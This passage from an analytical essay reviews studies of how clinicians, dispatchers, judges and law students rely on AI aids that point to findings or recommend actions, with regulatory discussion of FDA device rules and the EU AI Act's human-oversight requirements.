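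But once the reader has clicked on a spot, the software's response is close to a verdict on it. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) shows how people use that response. Just over 40 non-experts looked for clusters of specks in artificial images, with and without software that showed its findings on request. When they clicked on a spot and a finding appeared, they usually accepted it, marking 93% of the true findings and 71% of the false ones. They also clicked on a median of about 108 spots where the software showed no finding, and marked only 1.2% of those. They seem to have used the absence of a finding to rule out doubtful spots.

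That would be dangerous if the spot were a real cluster that the software had missed. The images contained only four such clusters per person, too few to show how often it happened. As with ordinary marks, the risk is greatest for faint cancers, which the software tends to miss.

Overall, the software made no significant difference in this experiment. Sensitivity was 67.3% without it and 65.7% with it, and false positives hardly changed. One likely reason is that the software could help only with clusters participants had already noticed. Of the 36 clusters with a finding available, they queried a median of 15. Artificial images also lack the anatomy that radiologists use to decide where to look.

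In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score for the whole image. People spent longer on images with high scores and made at least a third more false positives on those scoring above 7 out of 10, but did not find significantly more clusters. When a queried spot had its own score, they relied on that and largely disregarded the image score.

So the order in the first section's table, from search results to action, doesn't match how much of the search each format leaves to the reader. An ordinary mark contains no conclusion, which protects the reader's interpretation, but it does part of the search and encourages her to leave the rest to the software, which somewhat weakens her own search. A score shown only on request has roughly the opposite effect, because it gives her much more information about a spot but she has to find the spot herself.

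Which of these is better depends on why readers miss cancers. *Analysis of Observer Performance Based on Probing Patterns in an Interactive CAD* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008) used the clicks as a record of what readers had noticed. Seven readers clicked on 80.8% of the cancers but would have detected only 46% at a threshold that recalled 10% of healthy women. The researchers concluded that readers had noticed most of the cancers they missed but misinterpreted them.

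That conclusion depends on the threshold. The readers reported 68.8% of the cancers at some level of suspicion and never clicked on 19.2%. If they reported none of the cancers they hadn't clicked on, about three fifths of the 31.2% they left unreported were failures of search. The readers also clicked on nearly 14 places per case, and some clicks may have landed on a cancer by luck.

### From students to radiologists

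Most of the Warwick participants were students who had learned to recognise a few tumours. In Kunar's second experiment, participants took about 1.3 seconds to give their first answer, while Taib's readers spent around 25 seconds on a case. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and even the "rare" tumours usually appeared on one image in ten. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many cancers radiologists would miss.

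The researchers argue that visual search works in much the same way in everyone, so a display that distracts students should distract radiologists too. That is plausible for how a bright box draws attention, but less plausible for trust, because a radiologist can judge a marked spot for herself and may have years of experience with software that was wrong. The Nijmegen results are another reason for caution. Radiologists and non-radiologists were almost equally accurate without software, but the non-radiologists gained 14 points from hidden findings and the radiologists gained about four, so similar unaided skill did not lead them to use the software in the same way.

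Hidden findings also can't help with a cancer that the reader never notices. Samulski and colleagues found that readers failed to query 12% of the software's correct findings. They suggest showing the most suspicious unqueried findings as ordinary marks once the reader has finished. That would catch some oversights but bring back the drawbacks of ordinary marks.

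## Colonoscopy AI and the skill of doctors who use it

In a colonoscopy, the doctor creates the images as she works, whereas mammography software marks an image that already exists. She guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching a monitor for polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Detection software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The software does not diagnose what it marks, so the doctor has to judge whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

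This is the plainest form of pointing, but the software depends on the doctor in a way that mammography software doesn't. Doctors miss polyps either because they don't recognise one on the screen or because they never bring it into view (Xu, 2026, *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*). The software can help only with the first problem, because it can't draw a box around a polyp hidden behind a fold that the doctor hasn't inspected.

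### More polyps, mostly tiny ones

Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) collected 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. In 42 of the trials, the rate was higher with AI than without. The three systems with the best evidence raised it by 15% to 26% in relative terms. Another analysis, summarised in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, found that the rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI and the share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%.

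Most of the extra growths are tiny. In the 13 trials that Xu analysed, doctors with AI found somewhat more polyps of up to 5 mm but almost no more of the larger ones. In the analysis that *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes, doctors found advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. In a trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test, they found them in 34.8% with AI and 34.6% without, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain only in one subgroup, where it came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

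Whether AI prevents cancer is still unclear. A US national comparison, which HMP Global Learning Network reported from a conference in May 2026, found that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. But the two groups had their colonoscopies in different years. The same data show advanced adenomas in fewer than 0.2% of patients, far below the rate in trials, so most of them are probably missing from the records.

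### Four Polish centres before and after AI

All of these trials measured performance with the AI switched on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined performance with it off. (Melina Kunar, who ran the Warwick experiments, is a co-author.) Four Polish centres had installed detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial in which the date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before installation with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software.

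The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that the result was a surprise.

The fall was very uneven. The "after" figures for the individual centres below come from subtracting the published "before" counts from the totals.

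| Examinations without AI | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% of 197 | 21.0% of 157 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% of 198 | 20.9% of 110 |
| Centre 3 | 39.7% of 199 | 27.6% of 192 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% of 201 | 19.0% of 189 |
| All | 28.4% of 795 | 22.4% of 648 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2% and the drop is no longer statistically significant, although excluding the centre with the largest drop is bound to weaken the result.

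The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found eight cancers after installation, compared with six before. If the doctors did get worse, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, which are also the ones AI helps doctors find.

### Fewer adenomas found, or fewer to find

Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, so they could not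 check whether doctors were hurrying.

The mix of patients may have changed too. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before. But the records did not give the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the analysis could not fully adjust for any change in why patients were examined.

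The detection rate with AI during the second period was 25.3%, between the two rates without it. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial at these centres would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and shown a gain from AI, even though the same doctors had managed 28.4% before they used it. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, randomised trials in which the same doctors work both with and without it will exaggerate its benefits.

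But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both rates would be lower, and the comparison within the second period would be the fair one. The study had no group of centres that never adopted AI. Such a group could have helped settle this, because the suspension would have affected those centres as well.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. The researchers chose a short period so that fewer other things would change. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

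### Results from 2026

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing lasting skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

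| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a drop in odds as steep as the Polish one, but not a fall of about five percentage points.

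The trial is less reassuring than it looks. It did not count polyps under 5 mm, which are probably where any loss of skill would appear. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but by the last phase they had about 17 months more practice than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

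Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Working with the boxes might create a habit of waiting for them that fades after doctors stop using the software. This would fit Osmani's suggestion of changed habits, but the studies also differ in country, software and outcome, so the explanation is untested.

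A third study, which covered a longer period, found that doctors who worked both with and without AI did not get worse. Taishi Okumura's team followed 53 doctors through 4,712 examinations over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). On examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. However, the patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8%, against 0.7% with it). In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team attributes this to unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, since these cancers averaged 2 cm across and would be hard to overlook, but it means that matching had not made the two groups alike.

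AI could also affect whether trainees acquire the skill in the first place. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. The little evidence so far points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained conventionally, but the study covered only six doctors.

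### Where doctors look

If doctors do come to wait for the AI's boxes, their eyes should move less. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 colonoscopy videos to 21 people, about half of them novices, once with boxes and once without. With the boxes, the median distance viewers' eyes travelled fell by about 6%, from 249 to 233 cm, much like the small drop in fixations among Taib's mammogram readers. On videos with only false boxes, the distance fell by 11%.

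The shorter search didn't make viewers miss more polyps. They found a median of 16 out of 17 with or without the boxes, so the videos were too easy to reveal a loss. They also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often with the boxes, in a median of six videos compared with four. The software usually spotted a polyp within 1.2 seconds, but people took about 2.9 seconds to respond whether or not they had its help, perhaps because they checked each box before reacting.

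People watching a video can't steer the camera, but in a real examination, a doctor who looks around less may also inspect less of the bowel. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* describes a study that could test this. Doctors wore eye-tracking glasses during live examinations of 52 patients. The registry lists the study as completed.

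Pointing can also be used to widen a doctor's search. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a randomised trial in which a system tracked doctors' eyes and guided their gaze towards the edges of the screen. The system doesn't look for polyps, so a doctor who sees no prompt has no reason to think that the bowel is clear. The adenoma detection rate was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without it, and the examinations took about the same time. However, doctors knew when they had the guidance, which may have made them try harder, and they found no more advanced adenomas with it than without it.

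### A loss that good results can hide

A doctor's results with AI can improve while her ability to work without it declines, which is the second of the three senses of preserved judgment. Suppose she brings a share *v* of polyps into view and would recognise a share *u* of those by herself. Without AI, she finds *v* × *u* of all polyps. If the software marks a share *m* of the visible ones, and she accepts every correct box and still recognises the same share of the rest, she finds

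*v* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*).

The table uses invented numbers, with *m* set at 90%.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original skill (*v* = 90%, *u* = 80%) | 72% | 88% |
| Recognises fewer polyps (*u* = 60%) | 54% | 86% |
| Brings fewer polyps into view (*v* = 70%) | 56% | 69% |

In the second row, the doctor has lost a quarter of her ability to recognise polyps, but her results with AI drop by only two points. A hospital that tracked only those results would hardly notice the decline. She would also catch fewer of the software's mistakes, finding 60% of the visible polyps it failed to mark, down from 80%. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured this directly.

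The third row is worse for patients because the software can't compensate. It also resembles the Polish results, where detection with AI was lower than the original rate without it. But that difference was not statistically significant, and a change in patients would produce the same pattern.

Some loss of practice may be acceptable. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and focus on other tasks, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

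Separate measurement would reveal the loss in the second row. The case for practice without AI is less certain, because the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations without it. If AI caused their decline, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it.

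## Flags compared with recommendations in emergency calls and courts

None of the mammography or colonoscopy studies compared the same AI judgment presented as a flag and as a recommendation. Researchers have come closer to that comparison in emergency calls and courts, where people work mostly from words and have to choose an action.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental-health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

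One group had no AI. The other four saw output from GPT-2, an early language model, in either a fair version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Two of these groups saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw the same output presented as flags, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", with no flag where the model would have recommended medical help. Each group had about 80 to 100 clinicians and 95 to 115 non-experts.

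The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. A figure of 1 means his identity made no difference.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians: African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
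| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased recommendations are statistically significant. Without AI, participants showed no detectable prejudice, although the summaries stated race and religion so openly that they may have been more careful than usual. Both clinicians and non-experts became more willing to send the police to African-American and Muslim men when given biased recommendations, but not when given biased flags.

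A result that is significant in one column but not in the next doesn't prove that the columns differ. The published confidence intervals suggest that the gap between recommendations and flags is fairly clear for religion but could be due to chance for race.

### Did people use the flags or ignore them?

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's mistakes, but people may also have simply ignored the flags. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it recommended medical help, and non-experts' odds were 3.8 times as high. For biased flags, the corresponding ratios were 0.87 and 0.99, so a flag made essentially no difference. If people were ignoring the flags, they avoided the model's bias but also got no help from it.

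The non-experts' results fit this explanation well, because they didn't significantly follow the fair model's flags either (odds ratio 1.18). Clinicians did follow the fair flags (1.57, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.38). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians used the good flags and rejected the bad ones, as advocates of pointing hope. However, the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant. The study measured whether decisions differed by race and religion, not whether they were right, so we don't know what the non-experts lost by ignoring the fair flags.

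The flags were not pure pointing outputs. They put the whole call in a category and didn't direct anyone to a particular sentence. Given the instructions, "risk of violence" also came close to meaning "call the police". The two formats therefore carried almost the same information, and people still responded very differently when the message named an action. (The recommendation groups also saw a message on every call, which may have strengthened the effect, as it seemed to in Patterson and Kunar's experiment.)

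A trial on real emergency calls shows that people can lose the benefit of good flags by disregarding them. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software in Copenhagen that analysed calls as they happened and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. The software hid the alert for a random half of the suspected arrests. When the software was right, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They failed to recognise 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen.

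The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since 82% of the alerts were false. But the researchers' figures imply that obeying every alert would have sent only about 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest recognised, which many people would consider worthwhile. The dispatchers kept their own judgment, but some patients would have been better off if they had followed the alerts.

People can use an AI's help without obeying it, though. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. An AI that was right 70% of the time gave some participants a recommendation and let others explore evidence and uncertainties without one. Overall accuracy was about the same with either kind of help as with none. But compared with people without AI, those who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence,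 while those who saw only evidence kept roughly the same standard. The evidence-only group did consider what they were shown, since they spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a bare recommendation.

Benk and Miller call the lower standard a "hidden bias". That may be too harsh, because participants were already strongly inclined to reject themes, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistakes do more harm.

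### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a court officer describes a newly arrested defendant to a judge over the phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, officers used a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points for things like pending cases and missed court dates. The officers could tell the judge whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). In June 2011, a new state law kept the checklist but added a recommendation not to require money from anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

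*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk information behind it. In about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. High-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, saw no similar rise.

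Some of that rise may have come from the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had previously been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for those just below. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because the label changed at that line and defendants above it more often had felony convictions. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases, and allowing for the rest puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants just above the line, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

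Unlike the non-experts in the hotline experiment, the judges also clearly responded to labels that came with no advice of their own. Defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk received the same recommendation, but judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for those labeled "low".

### Who takes the blame

Judges could already hear the risk level, so this recommendation should have had little effect if it only told them about risk. The clearest test is defendants arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero points. Any judge could see they were low-risk, but the share released without money bail still rose from 66% to about 81%.

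Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the error. If she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. Let *q* be the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, and *M* what that misconduct would cost the judge's reputation. Let *d* be the chance that a defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of detaining someone. She requires money when

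*q* × *M* > *d* × *D*.

Suppose *q* is 10%, *d* is 50%, *M* is 6 and *D* is 1. The left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so she requires money. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, *M* might fall to 4. The left side is then 0.4, and she releases the defendant even though her view of the risk hasn't changed.

The study didn't measure blame directly, and its results could have other explanations. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for overriding it. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright describes the mechanism more broadly, writing that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions". A recommendation in a state law protects a judge from blame more than one from a software company would.

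Other evidence from bail courts makes avoiding blame a plausible motive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. The election made a visible mistake more damaging to the judges but gave them no new information about the defendants.

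Even when an AI only points, the person responsible for the conclusion can choose the one that is easiest to defend. Withholding the AI's recommendation removes one possible excuse, but a flag can also affect who gets blamed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and nearly 75% did when an AI had detected the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, or a third among jurors who learned how often the AI wrongly cleared scans.

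So a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to act on a flag she doubts. The figures were lower when the AI also missed the bleed, which fits Berry's point about malpractice defences. These incentives exist even when the software recommends nothing. For treatment recommendations, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability for following unusual AI advice. But *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that American experiments suggest jurors are more willing to blame doctors who reject the advice.

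The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who missed a bleed after reading the scan only once, when the AI had already flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. Reading first looks more responsible to jurors, although it made little difference in the Milan mammography experiment.

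People do not necessarily decide well when they resist an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it.

### Recommendations that reviewers could check

A default judgment is a court's ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year and have about four minutes for each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 requests that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that the court should have reduced the amount in another 10%.

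Researchers built an assistant that labels each legal requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains the label with quotations linked to the original documents, so it both concludes and points. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time.

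The students did over-rely on the assistant in the strict sense. On requirements where it was wrong, students who used it did somewhat worse than those without it, though they still caught most of its mistakes. These losses affected only a few cases and were smaller than the gains elsewhere. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. That would be complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

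Most of the gain came from fewer unfounded objections. The published precision and recall figures imply that, across the five requirements with any defects, students without AI caught 67 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 130 valid items. With AI, they caught 75 and wrongly rejected about 70. The students without AI were also a demanding comparison group, because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case. The court had rejected none of 92 randomly sampled requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. When court staff have so little time, keeping their judgment free of an AI's influence may not protect defendants.

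This experiment counts against a rule that AI should never recommend anything, as do some fact-checking results. But no group saw the quotations without the labels, so we don't know whether the labels helped. The quotations alone might have produced the same gain with less over-reliance.

An earlier experiment makes that plausible. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the summary, so both kinds of help came from the same analysis. Highlighting cut students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while the summary made no difference. But the researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged good enough to publish, so the experiment doesn't test what happens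 when the AI fails.

### Searching a file and searching an image

In the hotline experiment, participants had the whole summary, and in Kentucky an officer told the judge the facts. Neither the participants nor the judge had to search for evidence that the AI might have overlooked. These studies show how much weight people give to an AI's output once they know the facts, which is most relevant to a radiologist who has already noticed a spot and is deciding what to do about it. She would probably follow the word "recall" more readily than a bare mark. The studies don't show whether she would have found a cancer that the software left unmarked, which Taib's experiment tested.

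The legal experiments come closer because the reviewers did have to search. Debt cases averaged about 55 pages, and the assistant helped most when students had to search them for a particular date, balance or address. In a companion study to the highlighting experiment, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting didn't change the share of time students spent on each section of a complaint. This is mildly reassuring about marks in text, but the students also had specific questions to answer, which gave them a reason to read the parts that weren't highlighted.

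Reviewers using the default-judgment assistant had a similar advantage. If it quotes the wrong date, a reviewer can click on the quotation and see the error. If it misses a document and marks a requirement unmet, she has to look for the document herself, but she knows what she is looking for. The assistant gave an answer on every requirement, whereas someone reading a mammogram has no such checklist.

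## How the law separates advice from decisions

People in the hotline experiment treated a flag differently from a recommendation. American and European law also distinguish software that advises a person from software that decides. Some of these rules depend on what the software displays, and others on how much it affects what people do.

### Image software in the United States

The FDA sorts software that analyses medical images by its intended use. The definitions are in eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A "medical image analyzer" marks parts of an image or directs the clinician's attention to them in some other way, and its maker must not intend it to recommend a diagnosis. A separate category covers software that both finds an abnormality and characterises it, for example by rating how suspicious it is. The boundary between these categories is close to the one between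 pointing and concluding. (Triage software has its own category. It may alert doctors to an urgent scan but may not point to a place on it.)

Restricting software to pointing brings little regulatory relief. Image analyzers used to be in class III, the strictest of the FDA's three classes, which is why the ImageChecker needed full approval in 1998. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved them to class II, the same class as software that also characterises its findings. Manufacturers of both kinds have to show that readers perform better with the device. Whether the software points or characterises mainly determines what its manufacturer can claim about it.

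A product cleared as an image analyzer can still display something close to a conclusion. DeepTek CXR Analyzer, which the FDA cleared as an image analyzer in October 2023, draws coloured boxes around suspicious regions on chest X-rays. According to its entry on Innolitics, it does not provide a diagnosis. When it finds nothing, however, it displays the message "No Suspicious ROI(s) Detected" (ROI means "region of interest").

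Strictly speaking, this message describes the software's output, not the patient. But a radiologist has good reason to read it as a statement about the patient, as the figures for a similar product show. Lung-CAD draws boxes around lungs that look overinflated, and otherwise displays "No Lung-CAD ROI(s)". The FDA's clearance record (2023) reports results on 5,000 chest X-rays, 5.3% of which showed overinflation. Overinflation was present in 32% of the X-rays where the software drew a box and absent from 99.4% of those where it reported no regions.

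The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because software that always reported finding nothing would have been right 94.7% of the time. Still, when Lung-CAD reported finding nothing, the chance of overinflation was about one in 160, compared with one in 19 overall. That message is the software's most reliable output, although the FDA cleared it as an aid that draws boxes.

Both products also label every image they have analysed, so the negative message isn't needed to show that the software ran. Patterson and Kunar's experiment suggests that removing the message might help a little, since people missed more tumours the software hadn't marked when it displayed a message that cancer was absent than when it displayed nothing. But a radiologist could still infer from an analysed image without boxes that the software had found no cancer.

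Unlike the ImageChecker, the two products are also "concurrent" aids, so doctors can look at the boxes from the start instead of finishing their own reading first. That may be reasonable, since reading first helped little in some experiments, but it means the FDA's original argument for approving such software no longer applies.

The FDA now relies on experiments with readers instead. In DeepTek's experiment, 24 readers interpreted 300 X-rays. Their combined score for finding and locating abnormalities rose from 0.82 without the software to 0.89 with it, and every reader improved. This is good evidence that the software helps on average, but it doesn't show how readers did on the cases the software got wrong. The regulation requires manufacturers to break down their results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment, but it doesn't mention breaking them down by whether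 the software was right.

### Advice that a doctor can check

Software that doesn't analyse images can escape device regulation altogether. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
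3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is a sensible response to automation bias, but a lot depends on how the FDA interprets the third. In the 2022 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA wrote that people may be more likely to accept an output without considering other information if the software gives them a single answer instead of a list. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment therefore failed the third condition, and so did software that gave a risk score for a disease.

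This was a weak test of format because the list could be in order of priority. A doctor who sees three treatments ranked from best to worst knows which one the software recommends. Developers could also meet the condition by adding inferior options, which would give the doctor more to read without making her judgment more independent.

The FDA revised its guidance twice in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still treats software that gives a single specific output as failing the third condition. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, but in practice its maker can sell it without clearance. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software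 Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth condition. It still warns that urgency makes the bias worse, but no longer singles out software that gives one answer. In its new examples, software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can now benefit from the FDA's leniency, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours cannot.

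The FDA's approach depends more on the type of data software takes in than on whether it produces a conclusion, as another pair of examples shows. If a radiologist writes down her findings and software uses them to propose a specific diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to regulate that software as a device, provided she reviews and finalises the result. Software that analyses the image itself needs clearance, even if it only circles a spot.

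One argument for this is that a doctor can compare a recommendation with the written facts and guideline behind it, but she can't inspect why a program circled a group of pixels. The Los Angeles default-judgment experiment offers some support, since students whose AI linked its conclusions to quotations caught most of its mistakes, though they had much more time per case than court staff do. The fourth condition concerns whether the software is intended to make checking possible. The FDA says some developers may need to test this with users, but the exemption doesn't depend on how often doctors actually check.

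### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, particularly when the system provides "information or recommendations" for a human decision. Because this wording covers information as well as recommendations, a high-risk system isn't exempt if it only points.

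Its remedies suit wrong recommendations better than missed findings. Someone who knows about automation bias may question a wrong recommendation, and someone with the power to override can reject it. But when the software misses a cancer and displays nothing, there is no output to override. Awareness may not help either, since neither Skitka's explanations nor the Warwick warnings reduced this kind of miss.

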